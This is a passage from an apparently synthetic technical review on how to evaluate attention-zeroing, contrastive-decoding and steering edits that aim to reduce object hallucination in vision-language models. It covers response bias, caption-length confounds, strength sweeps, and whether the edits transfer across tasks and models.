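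The gains from partial weakening don't rise or fall steadily with the strength of the edit, although Hegde and colleagues call the results a graded dose-response. Removing a quarter of the layer's output produced twice the gain of removing all of it. The clearest finding is that full removal was the worst of the four strengths on this test.

### Separating bias from better discrimination

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, showed how misleading yes/no scores can be. They studied visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which scores each candidate word twice, once with the real image and once with a noisy copy, and combines the results:

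new score = (1 + α) × score with image − α × score with noisy image

The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the model would answer without using the image. On one part of POPE, where LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39% of questions, VCD raised that share to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" to 54% of questions, VCD raised the share to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding the instruction "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced gains comparable to those of the contrastive methods.

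In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced VCD's adjustment with one constant, added to the "yes" score on all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for the unmodified model and 85.0% for VCD. They chose the constant on the same questions, but a single number fitted to 9,000 answers can overfit only slightly. Any edit meant to improve a model's vision should beat this control, which uses no information about the picture.

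Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate how an edit would fare against it. Let H be the share of "yes" answers when the object is there, and F the share when it isn't. The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) gives the two standard measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

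A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of question better. A negative c means a bias towards "yes", and a positive c means a bias towards "no". In the paper's example, on a video task, Qwen2.5-72B is right 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%. Both have a d′ of 0.51, so they separate the questions equally well, but Gemini has a strong bias towards "yes" (c = −0.70) and Qwen has almost none.

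For VILA-U, the published accuracy and "yes" rate are enough to work out H and F, because half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes".

| | Unedited | Layer 0 zeroed | Layer 1 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 81.0% | 72.6% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy | 61.9% | 66.1% | 73.5% |
| "Yes" when the object is there (H) | 92.9% | 88.7% | 75.8% |
| "Yes" when it is absent (F) | 69.1% | 56.4% | 28.8% |
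| d′ | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| c | −0.98 | −0.69 | −0.07 |

Zeroing layer 0 removes about 190 false "yes" answers and 63 correct ones. Zeroing layer 1 removes about 605 false ones and 257 correct ones. Both edits mostly make the model less likely to answer "yes".

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a model with a d′ of 0.97 and no bias would be right 68.6% of the time. Adding a well-chosen constant to VILA-U's scores would therefore raise its accuracy by about 6.7 points, more than zeroing layer 0 does. Zeroing layer 1 and reducing layer 0's output to a quarter each beat the constant by about five points, so those two edits seem to improve discrimination as well. Hegde and colleagues could test this directly by adding constants to the scores they recorded.

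Other models can also show a real improvement alongside a change in bias. The attention edit in *CAST* (2026) reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's false "yes" answers from 274 to 120 on one set of 3,000 POPE questions, and its correct "yes" answers from 1,360 to 1,277. Its d′ rose from 2.23 to 2.45. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points, whereas removing the bias alone would have raised it by about half a point.

Some benchmarks pair each question whose answer is "yes" with a nearly identical one whose answer is "no", and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that always says "yes" scores 50% on single questions but zero on pairs. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) used this measure on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three such benchmarks. They shifted attention in the last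 eight layers from the tokens before the image towards the image and the question. Paired accuracy more than doubled on Winoground, a test of captions that differ only in word order. On MME, which has more questions about landmarks, artworks and films, the "yes" rate also fell but accuracy did not improve. Paired scoring is stricter than plain accuracy, but a constant shift can raise it too, so the control is still needed.

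### When most of the right answers are "no"

Zeroing layer 0 raised VILA-U's accuracy on AMBER from 39.7% to 56.6% (16.9 points), and zeroing layer 1 raised it to 63.1% (23.4 points). A program that answered "no" every time would score higher than either edited model, even though these gains look like the most impressive in the paper. About two thirds of AMBER's correct answers must be "no", because Lumina-mGPT, another model in the study, scores 66.3% on AMBER without any edit and answers "yes" to only 0.07% of POPE questions.

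*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calculates precision and recall only on questions whose correct answer is "no". It also reports accuracy on all questions, to keep a model from scoring well by always answering "no", but this gives little protection because so many of the correct answers are "no". A simpler safeguard is the measure in *HallusionBench* (2023), which subtracts the true share of "yes" answers from the model's share. For VILA-U on POPE, zeroing layer 1 reduces that difference from 31 points to 2.

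### Checking the gap between "yes" and "no"

Hegde and colleagues designed a check for edits that stop the model responding to its input. It has four steps:

1. For each POPE question, record the gap g = score for "yes" − score for "no", with and without the edit.
2. Separate the questions by their correct answer.
3. Within each group, divide the standard deviation of g in the unedited model by its standard deviation in the edited one. The result must be below 3 in both groups, so that the answers still vary from one question to another.
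4. In the edited model, subtract the average gap on "no" questions from the average gap on "yes" questions. The difference must exceed 0.5, so that the model still tells the groups apart.

Suppose the unedited gaps are 6, 4 and 3 on three questions whose correct answer is "yes", and 2, 1 and −1 on three whose correct answer is "no". The model outputs "yes" whenever the gap is positive, so four of its six answers are right. The standard deviation is 1.53 in each group. Suppose an edit then changes the gaps in both groups to −4.9, −5.0 and −5.1. The edit fails both tests because the standard deviation in each group falls to 0.1, about one fifteenth of what it was, and the two averages no longer differ.

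Liquid, another codebook model, fails in this way. Zeroing its layer-0 attention reduces its "yes" rate on POPE from 78% to 0% and makes every open-ended answer empty. Its POPE accuracy falls from 65% to 50%, the score for answering "no" to every question. On AMBER, however, accuracy rises by 1.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 2.9), so a researcher who looked only at AMBER would have reported a statistically significant improvement and missed the failure.

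After the same edit, Anole produces only blank space in open-ended answers, yet its AMBER accuracy rises by 15.6 points, almost as much as VILA-U's.

VILA-U passes the check, but an edit that only changes the model's bias can also pass. In the six-question example, subtracting 2.5 from every gap would make all six answers correct. The spread and the difference between the averages would stay the same, so the edit would pass. The unedited model already gave every "yes" question a larger gap than any "no" question, so the subtraction added no information about the images.

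The threshold of 0.5 is also lenient, because it ignores the spread of the gaps. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 3, an average difference of 0.5 gives a d′ of only 0.17, and the model would be right about 53% of the time at best. A better measure of discrimination would be d′ itself, or the probability that a random "yes" question has a larger gap than a random "no" question.

### Yes/no answers and captions favour different methods

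Hegde and colleagues compared their edits with VCD and with DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the last layer's scores with scores from an earlier layer. They tried 16 settings of VCD and 20 of DoLa on VILA-U. The best DoLa setting reached 79.4% on POPE and 79.5% on AMBER, well above every single-layer edit. The best VCD setting reached 72.9% and 70.7%.

Part of DoLa's advantage may come from how the answers were read. As DoLa's strength approaches zero, its accuracy should approach the unedited model's 61.9%, but contrasting with layer 0 gives 71.4% at each of the three weakest strengths tested. Since this gain doesn't change with strength, it probably comes from something else in the set-up. If the true baseline for the decoding experiments is about 71%, DoLa's real gain is about 8 points, not 17.5, and zeroing layer 0 does worse than making no edit.

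On captions for 500 photographs, the order changes. CHAIR_s is the error rate per caption, and CHAIR_i the rate per mentioned object.

| VILA-U captions | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall of objects | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.8 | 10.3 | 58.5 | 158 |
| Layer 0 zeroed | 17.6 | 7.1 | 51.6 | 78 |
| VCD | 20.6 | 10.7 | 43.9 | 84 |
| DoLa | 31.8 | 9.9 | 55.4 | 156 |

Only zeroing layer 0 lowers CHAIR_i by more than a fraction of a point. Hegde and colleagues conclude that decoding methods adjust a forced choice but don't change the process that puts false objects into free text. The comparison was a little unfair to DoLa and VCD, because they used the settings that did best on yes/no questions and didn't tune either method for captions. Still, a gain on yes/no questions is poor evidence that captions have improved. Chan and colleagues likewise found that their attention edits changed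 yes/no answers much more than other kinds of output.

### Fewer false objects or just fewer words

The edit that reduced false objects also halved the length of the captions. Suppose a picture contains ten objects and a caption names six, one of which isn't there. The caption's CHAIR_i is 17% and its recall is 50%. A caption that names only two objects, both real, has a CHAIR_i of zero but a recall of 20%. CHAIR_s is even easier to lower by saying less. VCD reduced CHAIR_s by 15 points while CHAIR_i rose slightly.

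To control for length, Hegde and colleagues cut each unedited caption to the length of the edited caption for the same photograph. This alone lowered CHAIR_i from 10.3 to 9.53. The edited captions score 7.13, so 2.40 points of the reduction are not due to shorter captions. The 95% interval for the full reduction of 3.17 points runs from 0.76 to 5.37. If the length-controlled reduction is about as uncertain, the lower end of its interval is close to zero.

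Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that edited captions still name about five objects, but that figure includes repetitions, and the number of distinct objects falls from 2.36 to 1.88. METEOR, which measures similarity to human-written captions, rises from 0.127 to 0.177, but the human captions are short, so cutting a 158-word caption in half could raise the score by itself.

The edit helped most on the photographs whose captions had the most false objects. The 76 photographs with at least two false objects lost an average of 1.59 each, while the other 424 hardly changed. Almost any rewriting of the captions would produce a pattern like this, because the worst captions have the most room to improve and some were bad by chance. The overall fall in false mentions, from 310 to 192, is better evidence that the edit works, but it was uneven. False oranges fell from 41 to 11, while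 false dining tables rose from 20 to 43.

Steering methods have the same problem. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that VTI lowered CHAIR_s from 53 to 36 but shortened captions by 18% and did not improve CHAIR_i. The original VTI paper had reported a clear fall in CHAIR_i with captions only 8% shorter.

Giving both models the same maximum length doesn't fully remove the difference in caption length. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes an edit that cut average length from 61 words to 30. With a limit of 64 tokens for both versions, CHAIR_s still fell from 28.0% to 21.5%, but the edited captions averaged about 28 words and the unedited ones nearly 50. Hegde and colleagues made a stricter comparison by cutting each pair of captions to the same length.

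A caption can also stay the same length but say less because the model repeats itself. The model then names fewer new objects and so makes fewer new mistakes. In *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), strengthening a steering edit on LLaVA-1.5 lowered CHAIR_s from 57.6 to 35.4 but raised a measure of repetition from 1.7 to 5.3.

The way the model picks each word also affects the score. Bendre and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s was 57.4 when it sampled words according to their probabilities, 57.2 with VCD, and 50.0 when it always took the most likely word. An edited model that takes the most likely word will therefore look better than an unedited one that samples, even if the edit does nothing.

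### Varying the strength of the edit

A single setting gives little information about why a score changed. Juanico and Atienza (2026), in *FLIP*, propose varying the strength from almost nothing to collapse and looking at the whole curve. They edit the vector that the model multiplies by its output matrix, after the last decoder layer and the final normalisation. Every component below a floor ϑ rises to that floor:

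z′ = max(z, ϑ)

With a floor of 0, the vector (−2, 0.5, −0.3) becomes (0, 0.5, 0). This operation doesn't refer to the image or the question, so there is no obvious reason for it to help.

Qwen3-VL-4B had to draw boxes around named objects in photographs, across 7,056 pairs of image and object type. Recall is the share of real objects for which the model drew an accurate enough box.

| Floor ϑ | −50 | −5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
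|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in recall (points) | +0.2 | +2.7 | +4.8 | +5.9 | +2.6 | −53.1 |

Recall improves over a wide range of edit strengths and then collapses, whereas a lucky setting would be more likely to appear as an isolated peak. But the shape alone is weak evidence, because Juanico and Atienza got similar curves by clipping large values and by adding the same amount to every component. They therefore require four further signs that the change is related to the task.

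Errors in counting objects should fall over the same range of edit strengths, and they did. An unrelated task should not improve in the same way, and accuracy on questions about which of two objects is on the left stayed flat or declined. Shuffling the vector's components should remove the gain. The gain should also depend on where the edit is made, and flooring the output of individual decoder layers did not reproduce the full pattern.

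The left/right questions are the most useful of these controls because they show that the edit doesn't raise scores on every type of question. The shuffling control is weaker because shuffling damages the model before the floor has any effect, and Juanico and Atienza compare the result with the undamaged model, so a loss is expected.

The four signs also don't rule out bias. Recall doesn't fall when a model draws extra boxes. If Qwen3-VL-4B tends to miss objects, an edit that makes it report more of everything would raise recall and reduce counting errors without changing the left/right answers. Measuring how many of the boxes are wrong would test this explanation.

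Juanico and Atienza present FLIP as a way to decide which effects deserve closer study, not to improve a model. The best strength also varies between models, since a floor of 0 lowers recall by 1.8 points in the 8B version of the same model. But the procedure would suit VILA-U, where Hegde and colleagues have already tested four strengths at layer 0. They would need to test more strengths, collect captions at each one, and add a task that the edit should leave unchanged.

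### Checks to run

- Report the "yes" rate, H and F next to accuracy. If H and F fall together, at least part of the gain may be a change of bias.
- Add one constant to every yes-minus-no gap, choosing it on separate questions. An edit that doesn't beat the constant has not shown that the model sees better.
- Score a program that always says "yes" and one that always says "no". A high score for either reveals a lopsided benchmark.
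- Measure the spread and separation of the gaps. A sharp fall in either exposes a model that has stopped responding to its input.
- Read open-ended answers from the edited model. Empty or repetitive text reveals damage that a one-word test hides.
- Report caption length, recall and the number of distinct objects with CHAIR, and cut paired captions to equal length. This catches an edit that avoids mistakes by saying less.
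- Use the same prompts, decoding and answer-reading code for every method. A very weak setting that differs from the unedited model points to a fault in the set-up.
- Try several strengths, up to the point of collapse. A gain at one isolated strength is probably luck.
- Make a random edit of the same size, as the developers of SAGE did when they directed attention to random parts of the image. If it helps as much, the gain comes from general disruption.
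- Test abilities that the edit was not meant to change. Removing text directions, for example, improved counting in several models but lowered their scores on spatial questions or everyday scenes.

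## Whether the edit carries over to other tasks and models

An edit that passes these checks may still work only on the task and model where a researcher found it. Users could avoid repeating the layer sweep for each new kind of question if the edit also worked on similar tasks, and they could take the layer from a published result if it worked in other models. Liu and colleagues claim that interfering layers carry over between similar tasks, but they found that the pattern of helpful and harmful layers differs from model to model.

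### Comparing tasks by their response to each edit

Liu and colleagues record the result of a layer sweep as a "task-layer interaction vector". For a task T and a model with L layers, it is

v(T) = (v_1, v_2, …, v_L)

v_i = accuracy with layer i edited − accuracy of the unedited model

A positive v_i means that layer i interferes with the task. To compare two tasks, they calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two vectors and use 1 − ρ as the distance between the tasks. Here is an invented example with four layers, in percentage points:

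| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −8 | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| Geometry | −6 | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Map reading | −13 | −1 | −7 | −3 |

The arithmetic and geometry profiles have a correlation of 0.98, and layer 2 is the best layer to zero for both tasks. The arithmetic and map-reading profiles have a correlation of exactly 1, because every map-reading value is five points below the arithmetic one, but every edit makes map reading worse. Correlation ignores this difference in height, which matters because a layer interferes with a task only if its value is above zero.

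A single layer that every task needs can also produce a high correlation between two tasks. The vectors (−40, +3, −3, 0) and (−40, −3, +3, 0) correlate at 0.97, even though the edit that helps each task harms the other.

### What the seven groups contain

Liu and colleagues used LLaVA-Next to calculate these vectors for nearly 100 tasks from six benchmarks and sorted the tasks into seven groups by distance. The group names in the table are theirs.

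| Group | Entries | Some that fit the name | Some that do not obviously fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 11 | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, statistics | Cities, informational texts |
| Analytical reasoning | 17 | Instance reasoning, visual reasoning | Magnets, maps, public health, image emotion |
| Scientific knowledge | 18 | Chemistry, physics, astronomy | Literature, art and design |
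| Integrative reasoning | 16 | Logical reasoning, accounting | Pharmacy, world religions |
| Perceptual categorisation | 18 | Scene understanding, reading text, attribute recognition | Force and motion, solutions |
| Predictive reasoning | 14 | Future prediction, velocity and acceleration | Music, context clues |
| Relational understanding | 15 | Physical, natural and social relations | Ancient Mesopotamia, state capitals |

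The quantitative group is the most coherent, and 13 of the 18 entries in the perceptual group concern perception. It is much harder to name an ability that the entries on magnets, maps, public health and image emotion require but those on chemistry and physics do not.

Even the quantitative group has a simpler explanation. Eight of its eleven tasks are categories of one benchmark, MathVista, which labels each question by both type and required skills. A geometry question can therefore count towards both "geometry problem solving" and "geometry reasoning", and any edit will have similar effects on two tasks that share questions. MathVista is also the only one of the six benchmarks that isn't purely multiple choice, so its tasks may group together partly because of their answer format.

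Ten task names, including economics, psychology and mathematics, each appear in two groups. Some may be different tasks with the same name, since MMStar and MMMU both have a mathematics section. If so, two sets of mathematics questions ended up in different groups, which counts against the claim that similar tasks respond alike. If the repeated names refer to the same tasks, the table of groups contains errors.

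Liu and colleagues don't report how they settled on seven groups or how much higher the correlations are within groups than between them. They also don't report how well each task correlates with itself, which would be easy to measure by splitting its questions in half, calculating a vector from each half and correlating the two. Many of the tasks have 30 questions or fewer. If the two halves of such a task barely correlate, its vector is mostly noise and its group assignment is unreliable.

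### Choosing a layer on one task and testing it on another

Liu and colleagues conclude from the groups that task-interfering layers "generalize across tasks with similar abilities", but they report no direct test of this. They always draw TaLo's probing examples from the task on which they then measure the gain. To test the claim directly, they could choose a layer on arithmetic questions, zero it while the model answers geometry questions, and compare the gain with that from a layer chosen on geometry. A layer chosen on an unrelated task and one picked at random would serve as controls.

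The layers that TaLo chose for LLaVA-Next on MMStar don't follow the groups. Coarse and fine-grained perception are both in the perceptual group, but TaLo chose layer 1 for one and layer 15 for the other. It also chose layer 1 for logical reasoning, which is in a different group. These choices don't support the claim, but with ten probing examples they are too noisy to refute it.

The bootstrap test raises a similar problem. Its repeated searches found different regions of the network for mathematics and instance reasoning, but one of the two "math" entries is grouped with instance reasoning. If that entry is the MMStar task, mathematics and instance reasoning have their interfering layers in different places despite their supposedly similar profiles.

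Hegde and colleagues come closer to a real transfer test. For 16 models, they report the effect of zeroing layer 0 on both POPE and AMBER, two benchmarks of yes/no questions about what a picture contains. In six of the models, accuracy rose on one benchmark and fell on the other.

The edit's effects on POPE and AMBER accuracy differed most in Anole, which produces only blank space in open-ended answers after the edit. The next largest difference was in a version of LLaVA that the researchers had built themselves, where the edit raised POPE accuracy by 7.6 points and lowered AMBER accuracy by 19.8. Before the edit, this LLaVA answered "no" to almost everything, and the edit raised its share of "yes" answers by 53 points on POPE and 41 on AMBER. The shift towards "yes" carried over to AMBER, but the gain in accuracy did not, because extra "yes" answers do much more harm on AMBER, where most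 of the correct answers are "no".

Edits other than zeroing have done better in this kind of test. Song and Yoo's attention edit at one fixed layer raised LLaVA-1.5's scores on several benchmarks. Gan and colleagues chose a layer and strength on CV-Bench, and the same settings also improved scores on other sets of spatial and counting questions. Both edits push the model towards something specific, such as a region of the image or a concept, so they may depend less on the benchmark than deleting a layer's whole attention output does.

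Other studies disagree about how much the best layer changes between tasks. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) cites earlier work on text models that found the best steering layer to be remarkably consistent across datasets. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) describes robot controllers that read their input from a single layer of a VLM. With the Qwen-2B backbone, the best layer moved from 3 on the LIBERO benchmark to 16 on CALVIN. That experiment trained a new controller for each layer, so its result is about reading from a layer rather than editing it. *Skip-It?* (2025) reports that redundancy in a VLM also depends on the task, with much more among text tokens in captioning than in question answering.

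These results are compatible if the datasets in the first case required similar behaviour and the tasks in the other cases did not. A layer that worked for a similar task is a reasonable first candidate, but it still needs to be tested on the new task.

### The same edit in other models

Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that the improvement generalises across models and datasets. This is true only in the sense that they found at least one layer that appeared to interfere in each model they examined. In their supplement, they report that the interaction vectors for the same task differ significantly in shape between models, and that a layer that hinders one model may not hinder another. They attribute this to differences in architecture, training data and objectives, and conclude that no fixed rule for removing layers will work everywhere.

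The broad role of layers at each depth is more consistent across models. *Skip-It?* reports that the answer's attention to the image is concentrated in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and a LLaVA-NeXT model built on Mistral. But the exact layers can differ even between models with similar names. Palacios and colleagues found that LLaVA processes the image and passes information to the text in the same layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, layers 6 to 12 still process the image, but blocking the text's access to the image in those layers does not affect performance. Zeroing attention in layer 8 would therefore disrupt different processes in the two models.

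Hegde and colleagues ran the widest test of one edit across VLMs, comparing 16 released models and nine that they built to test their explanation. The table shows how zeroing attention in layer 0, the first decoder layer, affects POPE accuracy in nine of the released models. The "passes" column refers to three tests for the mechanism that the edit targets.

| Model | Language model inside it | Passes the three tests | Unedited accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
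|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-U | Vicuna-7B | Yes | 61.9 | +4.23 |
| Lumina-mGPT | Chameleon-7B | Yes | 49.9 | +0.1 |
| Chameleon | Chameleon-7B | Yes | 50.2 | −1.4 |
| Liquid | Gemma-7B | Yes | 65.0 | −15.0 |
| Anole | Chameleon-7B | Yes | 65.9 | −16.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Vicuna-7B | No | 86.0 | −0.7 |
| HaploOmni | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 83.0 | −16.1 |
| Emu3 | Emu3 | No | 79.1 | −30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 84.7 | −34.3 |

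VILA-U is the only model in the table with a clear gain. Hegde and colleagues argue that the different results for VILA-U, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL are hard to explain unless the edit removes a specific mechanism that, of the three, only VILA-U has. But Liquid and Anole, which they say have the same mechanism, fell to about 50%, as did Qwen2.5-VL and Emu3, which they say lack it. A collapse under this edit therefore doesn't indicate whether a model has the mechanism.

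The language model inside the VLM may explain more of the pattern. VILA-U and LLaVA-1.6, both built on Vicuna-7B, did not collapse, and UniTok, also built on Vicuna, gained 1.9 points. Qwen2.5-VL and HaploOmni, both built on Qwen2.5-7B, each lost at least 16 points. Perhaps Vicuna, unlike Qwen2.5, can work without attention in its first layer, whatever form the images take. These few models are not enough to establish this, but a user with a Qwen-based model has good reason not to copy the edit from VILA-U.

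The best layer varies even among models that pass the tests. Zeroing layer 1 helped VILA-U more than zeroing layer 0 did, but it improved Liquid by only 1.5 points and Chameleon by 1.3, both too small to distinguish from zero. Zeroing layer 1 also raised the share of "yes" answers in Chameleon from 22% to 66%, but lowered it in VILA-U.

### Three tests for the mechanism

VILA-U and the other models that pass the tests are quantised, which means they use a codebook for images. Hegde and colleagues think this can cause hallucination because a small disturbance may cause a patch to be matched to an unrelated codebook entry, and the early layers then pass the error on to the rest of the model. They designed three tests for this mechanism, each using 500 pairs of clean and corrupted inputs. The corrupted input was a different image in 300 pairs and had random noise added to the image vectors in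 the other 200.

The divergence test measures how much the corruption changes the residual stream at each layer:

divergence = |h_clean − h_corrupted| / |h_clean|

If the clean vector is (3, 4) and the corrupted one is (3, 2), they are 2 apart and the clean vector has length 5, so the divergence is 2/5, or 0.4. To pass, a model must reach a divergence of 0.4 somewhere in its first eight layers and again at layer 12 or later. VILA-U reaches 0.93 at layer 2 and 0.72 at layer 16. Emu3 fails because its divergence starts at 0.44 but never exceeds 0.22 in the later layers.

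The attention test measures attention from the prompt's last token to the image, summed over all heads. For models like VILA-U, the total must be at least 15 in layer 0. For models that put image and text tokens in one vocabulary, the total covers the first eight layers, which makes the test much easier to pass. With 32 heads per layer, a total of 15 means that an average of 47% of the attention goes to the image when the total covers one layer, but only 6% when it covers eight. Liquid scores 2.5 in layer 0 and 19.2 over the first eight layers, so it passes only under the eight-layer rule.

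The codebook test adds noise to an image vector and checks whether it ends up closer to another input's codebook entry than to its own. A model passes if this happens more than 80% of the time. Every model with a measured rate passes, and all but one score 100%, so in practice the test mainly excludes models that have no codebook.

Ten models pass all three tests, five of them released models and five built by the researchers. The division depends heavily on the divergence threshold. Of the values Hegde and colleagues tried on the 19 models with measurements, only 0.4 produced the reported split. A threshold of 0.35 lets in a rejected model, and 0.45 excludes an accepted one. They left one model, Lumina-mGPT, out when setting the thresholds, and it passed. But it already answers "no" to almost every POPE question, so the edit had almost nothing to change and its result could not confirm the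 prediction.

The paper says the six released models with ordinary projectors, including LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, fail the attention test, but there are no published measurements for them. A control model built from LLaVA-1.6's language model and image encoder scores 25.5, well above the threshold, so LLaVA-1.6 might pass if someone measured it.

Passing the tests also doesn't reliably predict whether the edit will help. The ten models that pass lost an average of 2.4 points on POPE. The largest gain among all the models, 7.6 points, was in one that fails, the same home-made LLaVA whose AMBER accuracy fell by almost 20 points. The tests may identify a shared way of processing images, but users would still have to measure the edit's effect on their own model.

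### Installing the mechanism with a quantised projector

Released quantised models differ from ordinary ones in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of quantisation. Hegde and colleagues therefore started with LLaVA-1.6, froze its language model and image encoder, and trained two new versions of the projector between them: a linear map followed by a codebook with 16,384 entries, and an ordinary two-layer network. They trained both for 2,000 steps on the same 50,000 captions.

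| Measurement | Quantised projector | Ordinary projector |
|---|---|---|
| Largest divergence, first eight layers | 1.28 | 0.21 |
| Largest divergence, layer 12 onwards | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| Attention to the image in layer 0 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| "Yes" answers on POPE, unedited | 85.5% | 13.7% |
| "Yes" answers on POPE, layer 0 zeroed | 14.1% | 8.7% |

Attention to the image was nearly the same in both models, but only the quantised one passed the divergence test and changed most of its answers after the edit. Hegde and colleagues conclude that the language model already sends image information through layer 0, and that quantisation makes this information misleading.

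The experiment is good evidence that the projector can change how a model responds to an edit. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, because neither new model could answer the questions. Their POPE accuracy was 53.0% and 50.1%, compared with 86.0% for the original LLaVA-1.6. Zeroing layer 0 in the quantised model reversed its preference for "yes" but raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. The projectors also differ in more than quantisation, since one is linear and the other has two layers, so a linear projector without a codebook would have been a cleaner control.

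Zeroing layer 0 had inconsistent effects on four versions of the quantised model with other codebook sizes, even though they share the same language model, encoder and training data. All four passed the tests. The edit raised the share of "yes" answers by 0.5 points with 1,024 codebook entries and 13.4 with 4,096, but lowered it by 71.4 with 16,384 and 22.8 with 65,536. Each model used only between 82 and 158 of its entries. Hegde and colleagues call the increase with 4,096 entries an unexplained anomaly.

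They also tried the reverse experiment, fitting an ordinary projector to VILA-U's language model and training it for 2,000 steps. The divergence remained, and the share of "yes" answers rose from 81% to 99%. They infer that the mechanism is in the language model's weights. That is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where a new projector produced the mechanism while the language model stayed frozen. The 2,000 steps may have been too little training, and they acknowledge that a longer run might remove the effect.

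### Carrying a direction from one model to another

A steering vector depends on both the layer and the model's internal coordinates. Hegde and colleagues derived VTI steering directions separately for different models and found that no two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.054. They conclude that researchers must derive the direction again for each architecture.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the cosine between random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020, in models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.054 is therefore somewhat larger than chance would usually produce for one pair, but it means that only 0.3% of either direction's squared length lies along the other.

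Two models' directions can have the same function even when the cosine between them is near zero. Suppose that adding (1, 0) to a model's two-dimensional hidden state makes it answer "dog". If we swap the two coordinates throughout the model and adjust the weights to match, it gives exactly the same answers, but its "dog" direction is now (0, 1), and the cosine between the old and new directions is zero. Nothing makes separately trained models use the same coordinates, so we would expect a near-zero cosine even if they represent the concept in the same way.

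Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested whether a rotation could correct for the difference. They made directions for six emotions in Ministral-3-8B and added them to the image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B. Copied directly, the directions had essentially no selective effect. They then ran both models on the same 3,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet and found the rotation R that best matched the two sets of activations:

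R = the rotation that minimises |X·R − Y|²

X and Y hold the centred activations from the two models, with one row per photograph. The researchers multiplied each emotion direction by R and added the result to Qwen3-VL.

| Direction added to Qwen3-VL | Average cosine with its own direction | Rise in log-probability of the target emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1 | 4.96 |
| From Ministral-3, unrotated | Near 0 | Near 0 |
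| From Ministral-3, rotation fitted on ImageNet | 0.47 | 3.33 |
| From Ministral-3, rotation fitted on neutral faces | 0.70 | 4.11 |

The rotation fitted on ImageNet recovered about two thirds of the effect without any emotion labels. Directions averaged over three models also worked in two sizes of Gemma-3, which was not one of the three. The low cosine similarity that Hegde and colleagues found therefore rules out copying a direction unchanged, but not transferring it with a fitted map.

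Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, transferred directions from a text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B, to a VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B. For each word, they found the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then fitted a rotation between the two models on 1,446 words, excluding the words they planned to test. When they rotated the difference between Llama's "elephant" and "dog" directions and added it to the image tokens of a photograph of a dog, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant. The answer changed only for the part of the image where they added the direction.

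Even within one model, cosine similarity between directions is an unreliable guide to how well steering carries over. Xing and colleagues found cosines of 0.15 to 0.31 between emotion directions made from text and from images, yet the two kinds had similar steering effects. In models that generate both text and images, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.38 between the cosine and how well steering carried over.

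Both rotation experiments made a model give a chosen answer, which is easier than making its answers more accurate. Rotation also doesn't help with zeroing, because a vector of zeros is the same in every coordinate system, so for TaLo only the layer number could carry over.

### Moving between sizes of the same model

A larger version of a model usually has more layers, so the layer number may not carry over even within a model family. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) took directions that affect unsafe tool use in small text models and transferred them to larger ones. They chose the layer in each model separately with a probe, then used harmless inputs to fit a linear map between the two layers.

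| Family | Layer in the smaller model | Layer in the larger model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 18 of 32 | 40 of 64 | 56% to 63% |
| Ministral-3, 8B to 14B | 21 of 34 | 20 of 40 | 62% to 50% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | 26 of 32 | 78 of 80 | 81% to 98% |

The chosen layer differed between model sizes in both number and relative depth. The probe may not have picked the best layer to steer, and its choice for the smaller Qwen model rested on only two unsafe responses. Still, the results give no simple rule for converting a layer number from one size to another. Bonás and colleagues also had to choose a new edit strength for each larger model.

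Direct copying works better between closely related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes swapping trained steering vectors between text models with the same width and depth, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned and mathematical versions. In most cases, the swapped vectors kept a meaningful part of their benefit, so further training had evidently left much of the original coordinate system in place. Reusing an edit therefore seems most promising when one VLM was fine-tuned from the other, although this experiment used text-only models and edited every layer.

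### How steering methods vary across text models

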